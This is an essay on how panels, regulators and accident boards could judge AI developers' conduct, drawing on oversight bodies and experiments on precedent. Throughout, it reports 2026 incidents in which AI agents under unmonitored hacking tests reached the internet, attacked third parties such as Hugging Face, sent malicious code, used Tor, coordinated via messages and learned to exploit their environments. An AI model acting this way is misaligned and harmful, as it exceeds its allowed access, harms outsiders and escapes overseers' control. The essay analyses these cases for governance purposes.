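The Oversight Board's ruling of 17 September 2026, *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views*, shows how narrow the binding part of its decisions is. The Board ordered Meta to remove a realistic fake video of a Scottish councillor appearing to excuse rape by refugees. A majority held that the video accused refugees as a group of serious crimes and so broke Meta's rules on hateful conduct. A minority thought it was aimed at the politician's supposed views and deserved more protection as political speech. Members also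 disagreed over whether the video, had it not been hateful, should have carried a prominent label, carried a milder one or been removed as misinformation. Publishing these disagreements helps later panels see which points the Board has settled. But the ruling would not oblige Meta to remove a similar fake of a different councillor, and the Board was judging the company that hosted the video, not the developer of the software that made it.

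Meta's Oversight Board has been willing to rule against the company. Of the 27 early decisions that Wong and Floridi counted, 20 overturned what Meta had done. In one, Meta restored an Instagram post about breast cancer after the Board took the case, and argued that nothing was left to decide. The Board ruled anyway, reasoning that Meta could otherwise escape review whenever it chose by reversing its decision. Courts usually stop hearing a case when the two sides settle, so a panel for AI developers would do well to copy the Board's rule.

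The Oversight Board's weakness is that it depends on Meta for money. Meta funds the Board through a trust and appoints the trustees. Meta cannot take back what it has paid in, and the trustees may not remove a member for a decision on content, but Meta decides how much to pay in future.

In May 2026 Meta promised extra money to keep the Board running through 2028. Reuters' *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028* (2026) reported that the Board had not disclosed the sum. MediaPost put it at $13 million, less than half the $30 million a year Meta had promised in 2024. The Board's co-chair, Carozza, wrote in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* that Meta would continue to refer difficult cases. Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board*, citing unnamed sources, reported that Meta had cut the Board's funding significantly,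 that Meta's referrals had slowed, and that it had told members it might stop paying after 2028.

The Board had sharply criticised Meta in April 2025 for ending its US fact-checking programme. This criticism doesn't prove the budget cuts were a punishment, and Platformer's sources mentioned that Meta wanted to save money for AI infrastructure. But members must know that the company they judge sets their budget. Tolomia (2026) reported in *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running* that the Board has also wanted to work with AI companies. This would require changes to its governing documents, and Meta has not moved forward with them.

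Such a body is also expensive. Tolomia put the money received from Meta at more than $280 million and the number of binding rulings at more than 200, or about $1.4 million per ruling, although the money also paid for the recommendations. A panel on AI would hear fewer cases but would have to investigate each one more deeply. A levy on all large developers, at a rate fixed by law, could pay for it without letting any single company cut off its funding.

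Meta can also refuse the Board's requests for information, for instance if Meta decides that the Board does not reasonably need it. The Board usually needs little information from Meta, because it can read the post it is judging. A panel that had to find out why OpenAI resumed its tests on 7 July could not work if OpenAI could refuse its requests in the same way.

### Regulators, auditors and outside investigators

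No body that examines AI developers now, or soon will, passes all five tests. No accident board for AI exists, so its row describes a hypothetical one modeled on the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

| Candidate | Authority | Access to the facts | Independence from developers | Published reasons | Binds later judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State attorneys general | Can sue, but a judge decides | Subpoenas, which companies can resist | Yes | Only the state's side | No |
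| European Commission | Can fine | Can demand documents and test models | Yes | Likely if it imposes a fine | No |
| Auditors that developers hire | Depends on the contract or the law | What the contract or the law provides | Weak, since the developer pays | Uncertain | No |
| METR | None | By agreement | Takes no fee, but needs invitations | Yes, on agents' behaviour | No |
| AISI | None | Its own tests, and what developers share | A public body, but it relies on developers' cooperation | Yes, on its own tests | No |
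| Accident board | Can only recommend | Can compel evidence | Yes | Yes, on causes | No |

State attorneys general and the US Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, have the most authority. But an attorney general is a party to the case, not its judge, and because voters elect most of them, some may prefer cases that will make headlines. Regulators can still give guidance beyond a single case. The Commission has settled most of its privacy cases out of court, and the legal scholars Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog argued in 2014 that companies' lawyers study these settlements much as they would study precedents. This made the Commission's expectations more predictable, but a settlement seldom records what the company could have said in its defence, so the next company usually cannot tell whether the regulator has already rejected its excuse.

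External auditors will soon have regular access to several developers, under the White House accord and, from 2028, Illinois law. Financial auditing shows the danger of letting companies pay their own examiners. Before the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned more from consulting for Enron than from auditing it. Congress responded by limiting the consulting auditors may do for clients and creating a public body to inspect auditors. AI auditors could need similar supervision.

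An auditor usually answers a narrower question than a judge. It reports whether a company's practice matches a stated standard, such as the company's own safety framework, so a developer with a weak framework could pass every year. But an auditor with several clients would learn what careful developers normally do, which courts treat as evidence of reasonable care. Confidentiality clauses would probably keep that knowledge private unless the law required auditors to publish it in anonymized form.

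METR's investigation at OpenAI mostly left out the company's own decisions. If METR began to announce which staff or companies had acted wrongly, developers would have less reason to give it access. It may therefore be more useful giving evidence to a panel than judging developers itself.

AISI has the technical staff to recognise a badly run test, but it depends on developers for models with the safety filters removed. It could not judge its own incident, and it accepted this by planning a review by METR.

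### Accident investigators and the rule about damages

The NTSB investigates civil aviation accidents in the United States and serious accidents in other kinds of transport. The president nominates its five members and the Senate confirms them. It can subpoena documents and testimony. It also invites the airline and the manufacturer to lend engineers to an investigation, but keeps out their lawyers and insurers. It publishes the facts, its analysis and a finding of "probable cause", and recommends changes. It cannot fine anyone or order a company to make those changes.

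Federal law bars people from using any part of the board's report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages over the accident. Congress first wrote this rule in 1938, for an earlier aviation body. One purpose is to encourage pilots and engineers to speak freely, because the board's conclusions cannot be used against their employer in court. Another is to leave the decision to the jurors, who might otherwise adopt an official finding of cause even though the claimant and the airline had no chance to cross-examine the people who reached it. The rule also keeps the board's staff from spending their time as expert witnesses.

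The rule protects the board's conclusions more than its factual findings. Under the board's regulations, claimants may use the factual reports that its investigators write, and investigators may testify about what they observed but may not give an opinion on the cause. So a victim's lawyer gets the wreckage measurements and the cockpit timeline, but has to hire an expert to explain them.

An accident board for AI would have been useful in the July incidents because it could have questioned OpenAI's on-call staff about 27 June without the company's permission and published what it learned. But the NTSB often takes a year or more to finish an investigation, so an AI board would have to publish urgent warnings before finishing, as the NTSB sometimes does.

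Precedent would suffer if courts could not use an AI board's findings in damages suits. Each court would have to establish the cause again with its own experts, and two courts could reach different answers about the same failure. Judges deciding who should pay could not build on the best-informed account of the incident.

Even without the rule, a finding of cause would not be a precedent. Suppose the board found that the probable cause of the Hugging Face break-in was OpenAI's decision to resume testing without a suitable monitor. This would establish that the hazard had appeared before, which was factor p1 in the worked example. It would not establish whether the purpose of the test or the speed of disclosure outweighed that factor, so the next panel would have no ranking of reasons to follow.

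A country could have an accident board investigate and publish the facts, and a separate panel use those facts to decide whether the developer had acted wrongly. The panel would give reasons for its rulings, which would bind later panels. Neither body's conclusions could be used in damages suits. Staff who expect a panel to read their testimony might be as guarded as staff who expect a lawsuit, but aviation suggests that the effect is tolerable. The Federal Aviation Administration can punish airlines and pilots over the same events that the NTSB investigates, and they still take part in the investigations, though the NTSB's power to compel evidence must help. This arrangement would mainly disadvantage victims. Hugging Face, for example, would have to prove OpenAI's carelessness in court even if a panel had already ruled against OpenAI.

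### What incident repositories record

Several groups already record AI failures in public repositories, which seem like a ready source of cases for a new panel. Knight, McGrath and colleagues examined how 14 of these repositories were organised by looking at the fields each one fills in for every case, such as the sector, the harm and the company involved.

Ten of the 14 repositories had fields for harms, benefits or similar issues. Only one, a casebook by the Japanese technology company Fujitsu, explicitly mentioned ethics or ethical principles. None had a field showing where principles conflicted or how the people affected saw the matter differently. Some repositories linked related cases, and the AI Incident Database could mark one incident as a variant of another or list incidents with similar wording. But none had a field for relevant differences between cases, which a casuist or common-law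 judge most needs to know. The reviewers checked the repositories in about early 2023, so some may have improved since. They also looked mainly at structure, and the news reports behind an entry sometimes contain the missing detail.

In a larger project, *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) studied what happened after incidents. They took 9,705 entries from three repositories, using one news article for each entry. One language model extracted the responses reported in each article, and another sorted 6,893 entries into a taxonomy. To build the taxonomy, they started with an existing list of safety measures, such as testing and oversight, and added categories for other responses they found, including restrictions on a product, legal action, compensation and denial. In each repository, between 77% and 81% of the classified entries contained at least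 one response from the added categories.

These figures describe what newspapers reported. The same incident can appear in more than one repository, and newspapers rarely report fixes that a company makes quietly. A promise counts as a response even if the company never kept it. When a second model checked 375 extracted statements against their articles, it found 86.7% of them faithful.

The larger problem for someone judging conduct is that a company's response to an accusation doesn't establish whether it was at fault. A company may pay compensation because it was at fault or because a trial would cost more. Popchanovska and colleagues treat denial as a response that can prolong harm by delaying information that regulators and the public need. That is often true, but a company may also deny an accusation because it is false, and one article may not be enough to tell whether it is. The taxonomy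 groups court and police action together without recording what a judge decided or why.

An entry on the AISI incident might list the models, the software project and the end of the test runs. A panel would also need to know that AISI had once considered the risk of open internet access and had finer controls available, and how much weight an earlier judge had given each fact. Somebody has to add that judgment, and they can start without official powers. A small group could take the best-documented incidents, write reasoned verdicts on the facts as reported, and publish the dissents, much as the engineers' board does in its cases about unnamed engineers. The verdicts would not be binding, but a panel with legal authority could later adopt those that had stood up to criticism.

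## Experiments on whether codes or cases make judgments more consistent

A group that writes reasoned verdicts on AI incidents assumes that later judges who read them will judge more consistently. Researchers have tested versions of this assumption on software developers, sitting judges, Reddit users and language models, though not on cases about AI developers. The experiments measure both consistency, meaning that different judges give the same verdict in like cases, and correctness, meaning that the verdicts are right. Consistent verdicts can still be wrong, for example if a panel excuses every developer.

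### Software developers with and without a code

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional society, says its code of ethics should serve as a basis for ethical decisions. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested whether the code affects decisions, using 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. The participants imagined joining a company as lead developer and answered 11 short dilemmas, most based on questions programmers had posted online. Each dilemma offered two courses of action and an "unsure" option. About half the participants learned only that the company had strong ethical standards. The rest learned that its culture rested on the ACM code, and saw a short version with a link to the full text.

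The code made no statistically significant difference to the answers on any dilemma, for students or professionals. People who had seen it still disagreed with one another. On one dilemma, the students who had seen it split 14 to 13, with two unsure. Another dilemma resembled Volkswagen's "Dieselgate" scandal, in which software cut a car's emissions only when it detected an official inspection. Of the 49 professionals who had seen the code, 21 said they would write such software, as did 21 of the 56 who had not.

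The researchers also asked whether students had recognised a news story. Nineteen students mentioned Dieselgate, and none of them would write the software, whereas 12 of the other 44 would. Casuists could take this as evidence that a known case influences people when a code does not. But the researchers did not randomly assign knowledge of the scandal, and students who follow the news may already have been more careful. The dilemma was also almost a copy of the scandal, so students could recognise it without the kind of comparison that hard cases require.

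Participants said what they would do themselves rather than judging someone else's conduct. A larger sample might have revealed a small effect, and McNamara and colleagues cite several experiments outside computing in which people with a code made fewer unethical choices. The ACM code also consists mostly of broad principles, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of precise rules such as a reporting deadline.

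### One study before many ethics boards

Research ethics boards judge other people's plans under rules with legal force. Lee Green and colleagues sought approval for one observational study at 43 clinics of the US Department of Veterans Affairs, all under the same federal regulations. They reported in 2006 that one site exempted the study from review, ten gave it a quick review, 31 required a full review, and one rejected it as too risky.

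Under the regulations, boards must judge, among other things, whether a study carries more than "minimal risk". That term leaves about as much to judgment as "unreasonable" risk does in the OECD's principles for AI. The boards did not generally publish their decisions, so one board could not easily learn how another had ruled on the same study. Green's experience shows that judges can disagree widely even when they apply the same legally binding text. It cannot show whether a shared record of cases would have helped, since no site had one.

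### Sitting judges and an earlier ruling

*Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2016) describes an experiment in which US federal judges spent 55 minutes on an appeal based on a real war crimes case. A tribunal had convicted a Yugoslav army chief of helping another army that committed atrocities. The legal question was whether guilt required him to have specifically directed his help towards the crimes. The 31 judges whose results later papers analyse had briefs from both sides, the statute, the trial judgment and one earlier appeal ruling.

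The researchers randomly varied the precedent and the description of the defendant. Some judges received an earlier ruling that required specific direction, which favoured overturning the conviction, and others received one that did not require it. Some read about a defendant who regretted the war and later joined a reconciliation commission, and others read about one who had publicly ridiculed the tribunal.

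The earlier ruling had no detectable effect on the judges' decisions, but they upheld the unsympathetic defendant's conviction at a rate 45 percentage points higher than the sympathetic defendant's. Figures in *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) imply that when the earlier ruling supported conviction, every judge upheld the unsympathetic defendant's conviction, but only about 40% upheld the sympathetic defendant's. Law professors in a survey had predicted that the ruling would matter more than the defendant's character.

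The judges' written reasons discussed the earlier ruling, other legal points and policy, but never the defendant's character. This is a serious problem for a panel that wants its reasons to bind later panels. A panel might excuse AISI for running an unmonitored test because the panel's members admired a public safety body, and condemn a company for the same thing because they disliked the company. If both rulings discussed only monitoring, later panels would have to follow a ranking of reasons that had not decided either case, because Horty's model treats the stated reasons as the real ones.

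With about eight judges in each group, chance could have shaped the results. One result was odd: more judges upheld the sympathetic defendant's conviction when the earlier ruling favored overturning it. Posner and Saran add that remorse might have been evidence of the defendant's state of mind during the war, and so not wholly irrelevant.

A much larger experiment makes chance a less likely explanation for the weak effect of precedent. In *Judges in the Lab*, Spamann et al. (2021) gave a war crimes appeal to 299 judges from Argentina, Brazil, China, France, Germany, India and the United States. They varied the precedent, the defendant's character and a number that might influence the sentence the judges chose. The effect of precedent was barely detectable, and they estimated that it was smaller than the effects of the defendant's character and the number, both of which were legally irrelevant.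 The judges' written reasons differed between countries, but common-law judges as a group were not distinct from the others.

The earlier ruling came from the same appeal court whose judges the participants were playing, so it could persuade them but did not bind them. The finding therefore does not show that judges disregard binding precedents. Cynthia Norton, a US bankruptcy judge who sits under higher courts, said by contrast in a 2025 conversation with the law professor Rapoport that if the law compelled her to set a bad precedent she would "hold my nose and do it". A panel on AI with no court above it would be closer to the judges in the experiments. That strengthens the case for requiring it to say so and give reasons whenever it overrules itself, although the experiments did not test such a duty.

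### A rule and a standard for the same accident

*Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought* (Klerman and Spamann, 2022) examined whether a precise rule constrains judges more than a flexible standard. In the experiment, 61 federal judges had 50 minutes to decide a case in which a woman had been badly injured in a friend's car. Her pain and other non-financial losses came to $750,000. Kansas law capped damages for these losses at $250,000 and Nebraska law had no cap, so the judges had to decide which state's law applied.

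Judges who were told they sat in Wyoming had to apply the rule that the law of the state where the accident happened governs. Those told they sat in South Dakota had to apply the standard that the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case governs. The researchers took that state to be the one where both friends lived. They also varied where the accident happened and which friend was more likeable.

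The judges reached the result the researchers considered legally correct only 52% of the time, and the friends' characters had no detectable effect. The rates Posner and Saran report for each version of the case average out to judges following the rule about 77% of the time and the standard about 45%. Both figures are rough because the groups of judges who saw each version differed in size and averaged fewer than eight. A difference in this direction would favor precise rules, such as reporting deadlines, but Klerman and Spamann found at best weak evidence that rules constrain judges more than standards do.

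The rule and the standard also pointed to different states, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of precise wording from the effect of what the law required. Posner and Saran (2026) suggest in *Silicon Formalism* that many judges thought the Kansas limit unjust. Only 31% applied it, although 46% should have under the researchers' reading of the law. When the standard called for the limit and the injured woman was the more likeable friend, only 18% of judges applied it. The rest were probably using the freedom that the words "most significant relationship" gave them, and some may have read the standard reasonably, although the researchers counted departures from their own reading of the law as errors.

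### Language models as judges

Some language models have been far more consistent than human judges on the same materials. Posner and Saran ran the war crimes appeal 100 times on OpenAI's GPT-4o, 25 for each combination of ruling and defendant. When the earlier ruling supported conviction, the model upheld the conviction in 49 of 50 runs, and the defendant's character made no significant difference. In the accident case, GPT-5 chose the expected state's law in all 200 runs. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also chose it every time, but some older models did slightly worse than the human judges.

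Running one model a hundred times shows how stable its answers are, but the runs are not independent judgments, because a model with a mistaken view of the law could repeat the mistake every time. GPT-4o also worked from its own summaries of the trial judgment and the earlier ruling, because the full texts were too long for it. GPT-5 received all the materials in the accident case in full.

The models resembled law students more than judges. *Judge AI* draws on an experiment in which 91 students at elite US law schools decided the same war crimes appeal. *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (2024) reports that the students followed the earlier ruling and ignored the defendant's character, while the judges did the reverse. Eric Posner, a law professor at Chicago, used the models' resemblance to students to argue against treating consistency as the measure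 of a good judge. He asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" in an April 2026 lecture described in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*

Posner and Saran argue that experienced judges may depart from a rule when following it would be unjust. This defence works better for the accident case than for the war crimes appeal, because a judge can publicly defend full compensation for an injured woman, but few would openly defend treating a war crimes defendant leniently for being likeable. Even in the accident case, the driver who would have to pay could fairly complain that the outcome depended on which judge heard it.

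Applying a deadline to AI developers can also make judgments consistent without making them correct. A judge who always applies California's 15-day reporting limit will clear a reckless developer that reports on time and fault a careful one that reports a day late. The judge is right about who met the deadline, but the verdicts are badly misleading about which company behaved better.

### Cases against rules

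Chen and Zhang (2025) directly compared past cases with written rules in *Case Law Grounding*. They first released the work in 2023 as part of research on guiding AI models by example cases. Caputo (2026) notes in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* that the *Case Repositories* paper belongs to the same research. In Chen and Zhang's study, 35 members of three Reddit communities decided whether to keep or remove comments. Sixty paid online workers, in two groups defined by their experience of online abuse, rated how toxic social media posts were on a scale from 1 to 5.

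Some participants saw the community's guidelines or the rating instructions, marked which ones applied and gave a verdict. Others saw the 15 past decisions that software ranked as most similar to the new case. They marked each as a precedent or as not applicable, and the researchers worked out a verdict from the outcomes of the precedents. These participants also gave their own verdict, which did not have to match the researchers' verdict.

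People did better with past cases in four of the five groups, by 16.0 to 23.3 percentage points. Under the same procedure, GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, gained 20.8 to 32.9 points in those four groups. In the fifth, a community where people ask strangers to judge their quarrels, neither people nor the model did significantly better with cases.

In the four groups where cases helped people, the gain came from the binding step. Participants who read the 15 cases but decided for themselves did no better than those who read the rules. This fits the experiments with sitting judges, who also read an earlier ruling and remained free to depart from it. In the community that judges quarrels, the pattern reversed, and participants who read the cases did better than the rules group only when they were free to decide.

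The comparison favours cases in two ways. Participants with cases had their verdicts worked out for them, while those with rules did not, so the experiment does not show how well rules would have done if applied mechanically. "Accuracy" also meant agreement with what the community's moderators had decided, or with the group's average rating. Past decisions reflect habits of the moderators that the guidelines leave out, so they are a better guide to the next decision. If the moderators had treated some members unfairly, the method would have scored well by repeating that unfairness. Chen and Zhang therefore measured consistency with a group's own past judgments, which a new panel on AI would not have.

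Some of the results are also fragile. Participants judged comments in batches of ten, and the largest human gain, 23.3 points in a community about Covid-19, came from a single batch.

An older program, SIROCCO, used codes and cases together. Bruce McLaren, an American computer scientist, built it on the opinions of the engineers' Board of Ethical Review. Given a new engineering dilemma, it suggested relevant sections of the code and earlier opinions. McLaren compared its suggestions with the sections and opinions the board had cited, and found that it did better than a general text-search program. He designed it to help people reason rather than give verdicts, so the test measured agreement with the board about what was relevant. Such suggestions would help a panel on AI choose which cases to compare, the step where casuists most often go wrong. But somebody first had to translate the engineers'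 cases into a structured form, and existing repositories of AI incidents lack the detail needed for that.

### What a test for AI panels would need

The experiments suggest that the authority of a code or precedent matters more than whether it consists of principles or cases. Developers with a code answered much as they would have without one, and earlier rulings had little effect on judges who were free to disregard them. For most of Chen and Zhang's groups, past cases helped only when those cases determined the verdict.

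No experiment tested expert adjudicators under the conditions a panel on AI would face. Such a panel would judge a company from thousands of pages of evidence, with the two sides disputing what staff knew. The judges in the experiments worked alone for under an hour, from agreed facts or findings already made for them. In the Hugging Face incident, much of the disagreement would be over whether "OpenAI knew" in July what one team had seen in May, a question that comes before applying any code or precedent. Discussion among panel members might reduce such disagreement, or it might spread one member's mistake to the rest.

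Researchers could directly test whether codes or cases make judgments more consistent by giving the same incident record to, say, thirty panels of engineers, lawyers and safety specialists. Ten panels would get a principle code, ten would get earlier rulings with instructions to follow each one or explain why it didn't apply, and ten would get neither. The researchers could then compare how often panels in each group agreed on the verdict and on the facts behind it. Varying the company's reputation at random would show whether liking or disliking a developer affects the verdict without appearing in the stated reasons.

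Checking whether the judgments are correct would need a different test, because thirty panels can agree and all be wrong. Researchers could give panels disguised cases from other industries, choosing ones where a court later forced the company to release its internal messages. The panels would see only what was public at the time, and the researchers could then compare the panels' findings about what the company knew with those messages. This would test the panels' findings of fact, but no later document could settle the moral question of whether the company had taken too much risk.

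## Where comparisons between AI cases mislead

Testing a panel on disguised cases from other industries would work only if those cases resemble AI cases in the ways that matter. Anyone who applies the verdict in one case to another, whether a casuist, a judge or a user of Horty's model, also assumes that the two cases are relevantly similar.

### The form of the argument

An argument by analogy has a simple form:

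1. Case A had features F and received verdict V.
2. Case B also has features F.
3. Therefore case B should receive verdict V.

Two cases can share a feature without deserving the same verdict. Suppose a panel blamed a company that ran a hacking test with the safety filters off, and somebody argues that a second company deserves blame because it also had the filters off. This argument needs the further premise that the missing filters justified blaming the first company. If the panel blamed the first company because nobody was watching the test, and the second company had staff watching throughout, the argument fails. In *Analogical Reasoning* (2021), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein divides the process into five steps and says he thinks the most difficult is finding the principle that explains the earlier verdict. Likeness also depends on the question. In an example from the Stanford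 Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a knife is like a gun if the issue is weapons, and like a teaspoon if the issue is cutlery.

Sometimes F is only part of what justified the verdict. *Exemplary Reasoning* (Brewer 1996) discusses *Mills v. Wyman*, a Massachusetts case about a stranger who had cared for a man's gravely ill son. The father promised afterwards to repay the stranger's expenses, then refused. Earlier judges had enforced promises that people were morally obliged to keep, such as a bankrupt's promise to repay a debt that the bankruptcy had cancelled, and had written that moral obligation was enough. Chief Judge Parker agreed that the father was morally obliged to pay, but noticed that the people in the earlier cases had once owed legally binding debts, which the law later cancelled. The father had never owed one, so the court did not make him pay.

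### Whether analogy is reasoning at all

Sceptics think a comparison between cases depends entirely on a further premise, the principle that connects them. Schauer and Spellman, in *Analogy, Expertise, and Experience* (2017), explain the objection with a shopper who falls ill from a tin of contaminated artichokes and wants to sue the canner. The shopper's lawyer could cite *MacPherson*, the case about the Buick with the defective wheel, but asking whether artichokes resemble cars would not settle the claim. The lawyer has to say that Buick owed a duty because a carelessly made car endangers people, and that carelessly canned food does too. Once the lawyer has stated that principle, the sceptic sees no further use for the comparison.

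Alexander argues in *Bad Beginnings* (1996) that a judge can justify a decision only by moral reasoning or by applying an authoritative rule, so analogy has no separate role. He also thinks that past mistakes spoil comparisons with new cases. For example, a zoologist might have to classify a seal while accepting a colleague's list that counts whales and porpoises as fish, along with flounder and mackerel, and elephants and bats as mammals. A seal is like a porpoise in some ways and like a bat in others, and nobody can find the right principle by studying a list that is wrong.

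Richard Posner, an American judge and the father of Eric Posner, thought analogy belonged to legal rhetoric. In a 2006 review he wrote that the law professor Lloyd Weinreb "has confused how judges think with how they talk". *Analogies* (2006), a legal blog post that quotes the review, replies that giving reasons is part of a judge's work and that people often work out a solution while writing it down. That is true of careful judges. But the war crimes experiment partly supports Richard Posner's view, because the judges' written reasons never mentioned the defendant's character, which had apparently swayed them.

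In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), Sunstein defends analogy as a way for people to agree without sharing a theory. He argues that people in legal disputes often agree on a result and a narrow reason for it without addressing fundamental principles. Alexander, though a critic, illustrates the idea with disputes over lost property. English courts had let a finder keep banknotes from a shop floor, but had given gold rings from the bottom of a pool to the landowner. People with different views of property can agree that a brooch found on a window frame in a requisitioned house is more like the banknotes than the rings. The members of the National Commission reached agreement in a similar way.

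Weinreb, in *Legal Reason* (2005), holds that lawyers use the ordinary human ability to recognise the general in the particular, without which they could not think. Brewer concedes more to the sceptics. On his account, a judge who is unsure about a case looks at earlier ones and guesses at a rule that would sort them. The judge then checks whether a good reason supports the rule and whether the rule gives acceptable results elsewhere, and revises the rule or the reason if not. Rigoni adds that the sceptics' objections apply at least as well to their own theory, on which judges extract rules from earlier decisions. Sherwin (2006), herself a sceptic, still thinks that reading past cases helps judges foresee the effects of a proposed rule.

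The sceptics are right that a comparison needs a principle, but Brewer's account shows why cases are still useful. A judge may not think of the right principle until an earlier case suggests it, and needs other cases to test it. Alexander's zoologist is in trouble mainly because the list cannot be corrected. A panel that can overrule its own decisions can correct a mistake like the placement of the porpoise.

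Schauer and Spellman think people see different likenesses depending on what they already know. They found no evidence that lawyers are better than other intelligent people at analogy in general. Training in a field helps people see past surface likenesses in that field, but the skill does not easily transfer to others. A panel of lawyers judging AI developers would therefore need members who know how laboratories run tests.

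### Similar outcomes with different causes

The Hugging Face and AISI incidents look alike to an outsider. Both happened in July 2026, during hacking tests with the usual filters off, and GPT-5.6 Sol took part in both. In each, agents attacked third parties and left messages for other agents. Both involved tasks that seemed impossible. OpenAI reported that before the incident none of its models had solved any of 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on their message board. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt implied that there was no solution within the rules.

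The OpenAI and AISI cases involve different human decisions. OpenAI tried to keep its agents off the internet but failed, after receiving warnings, while AISI chose to allow access. If a panel blamed AISI for that choice, its reasoning would not apply to OpenAI, and a ruling that OpenAI ignored what its own staff had seen would not apply to AISI.

In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI both ran the test and trained the models, whereas AISI ran its test on Mythos 5, which Anthropic trained. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that in one training run, OpenAI's agents increasingly learned to exploit their surroundings when the proper tools were missing or broken, and that some were rewarded for it. A panel that blamed OpenAI for these rewards would need to compare it with Anthropic, because AISI is comparable to OpenAI only as the operator of a test.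 A judge who compares the two incidents as wholes may blame AISI for Anthropic's choices or excuse Anthropic because AISI ran the test.

In other tests, a configuration error put Claude online, which is a third kind of cause. According to Anthropic, Claude's instructions in those tests described a simulation with no internet access. A ruling on AISI's decision to allow access would not fit those tests, because the connection was a mistake.

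Causes take longer to establish than outcomes. According to The Decoder, METR accepts that a full investigation of an incident, including whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, could take weeks or months. A panel that rules within days will know what the agents did but little about why. It should rule only on conduct that the evidence already covers, such as how quickly a company told its victims.

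### The system changes between one case and the next

A coffee urn was about as dangerous in 1916 as in 1909, so Cardozo could safely compare a new accident with old ones. AI models change much faster. In November 2026, METR reported that the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need, was doubling about every 3.6 months. If the trend continues, that length will grow about tenfold each year.

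Suppose a panel ruled in November 2026 that a company was careful enough because its staff read a test's records once a day. At that time, the best public models could complete tasks of up to 27 hours. A year later, on the same trend, they could complete tasks of about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. The company's routine would be the same, but an agent could do far more damage between two readings.

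METR's figure comes largely from software tasks, and a model that can work ten times as long is not ten times as dangerous. The trend may also slow down. But a judge who relies on the old ruling has to give some reason to think the safeguard is still adequate.

Strict rulings can become outdated too. If monitors become cheap and reliable in 2027, a panel may reasonably blame a company for testing without one. Using that ruling against a company that ran its test in 2025 would be unfair, because monitors were worse and more expensive then. The panel has to record what precautions were available at the time, as well as what the models could do.

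OpenAI's new monitoring rule partly avoids the problem because it applies to models based on their capability. It requires a monitor on the written reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol in every training run or test in which the model uses tools. The rule will cover next year's models without a rewrite, but that kind of monitor may not be enough for them.

### The same conduct with and without harm

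AISI was lucky that the maintainer refused the malicious code. It was also lucky with a member of the public who, according to AISI, suspected the code was malicious and opened it in an isolated environment built for such software. If either had been less careful, the same test might have infected real machines. Philosophers call it moral luck when chance affects how much blame people receive, as when people blame a drunk driver who kills a child more than one who drove the same way but got home safely.

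Comparisons with past cases can mislead because most known cases involve damage, and whether conduct causes damage depends partly on luck. If every company a panel has blamed also harmed somebody, the next company that harms nobody will argue that the others were blamed partly for the harm. A broad ruling like the one in the worked example, which cited the earlier warning but not the harm, would answer that argument.

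People inside a company can make the opposite mistake and treat a harmless outcome as proof that a practice is safe. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986, hot gas had damaged booster seals on several shuttle flights. NASA's managers took the safe returns as evidence that the damage was tolerable. A laboratory whose agents have got online three times without hurting anyone could easily reason the same way.

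Judges can reduce the effect of luck by looking at how often something went wrong across many attempts. In AISI's exercise, agents took unsanctioned actions in about one run in twelve. That rate is much better evidence of the risk AISI was running than whether one maintainer accepted one piece of code. But this evidence came afterwards, so a judge has to ask separately how much of the risk AISI could have estimated beforehand.

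Harm still matters to a court that orders compensation, which has to know what the victim lost.

### Judges see only the cases that somebody disclosed

Axios reported that in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release testing. A panel formed that autumn would have had plenty of material on OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and AISI, but none on a company that had the same failures and kept quiet about them or had never looked for them.

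Case-based reasoning favors companies that disclose little about their failures. Such a company avoids a ruling on its own conduct, and when one of its failures does become public, its lawyers can list every way it differs from the companies already judged. Companies that disclose their failures supply both the precedents and the details that others use to argue that those precedents don't apply to them.

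Some cases are missing even from an honest organisation's records. AISI found its incident because one agent had used Tor, an anonymity network, and the security team noticed the unusual traffic. An agent that did the same things over an ordinary connection might have gone unnoticed. AISI said it would audit its past tests for similar behaviour. The audit is the right response, but it will probably make AISI's record look worse than that of a tester that does none.

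Comparisons can also mislead when outside investigators have different levels of access. The investigators at OpenAI were limited to events between 26 June and 13 July. Anthropic's agreement with METR covers records from outside the period of Anthropic's incidents and allows the company's staff to share confidential information. If METR finds more at Anthropic than the earlier investigators found at OpenAI, the reason may only be that METR had more access.

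A panel cannot compare companies by counting their known incidents. It could ask every large developer the same questions about the same period, if it can compel answers. It could also publish some rulings without the company's name, as the engineers' board does, and treat a concealed incident as worse than a similar one the company reported. Without such measures, its rulings could discourage developers from looking for problems, as Ramakrishnan fears lawsuits do.

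### "Every lab does it"

AISI wrote that giving agents internet access and switching off the developers' filters had been "common practice" in testing the most capable models. OpenAI made a similar point when California sued it. This is incomplete as an argument by analogy, because nobody has ruled that the other laboratories were right to do the same thing.

Common practice can still be evidence. If dozens of competent laboratories all failed to foresee a danger, that suggests it was hard to foresee. But laboratories may also share a failing because they all foresaw the danger and did nothing. A judge can tell these cases apart by asking whether people in the field knew about the danger, and whether a precaution was available at a reasonable cost. If either answer is no, the shared failing is a good excuse. Otherwise, each company fell short along with the rest of the industry.

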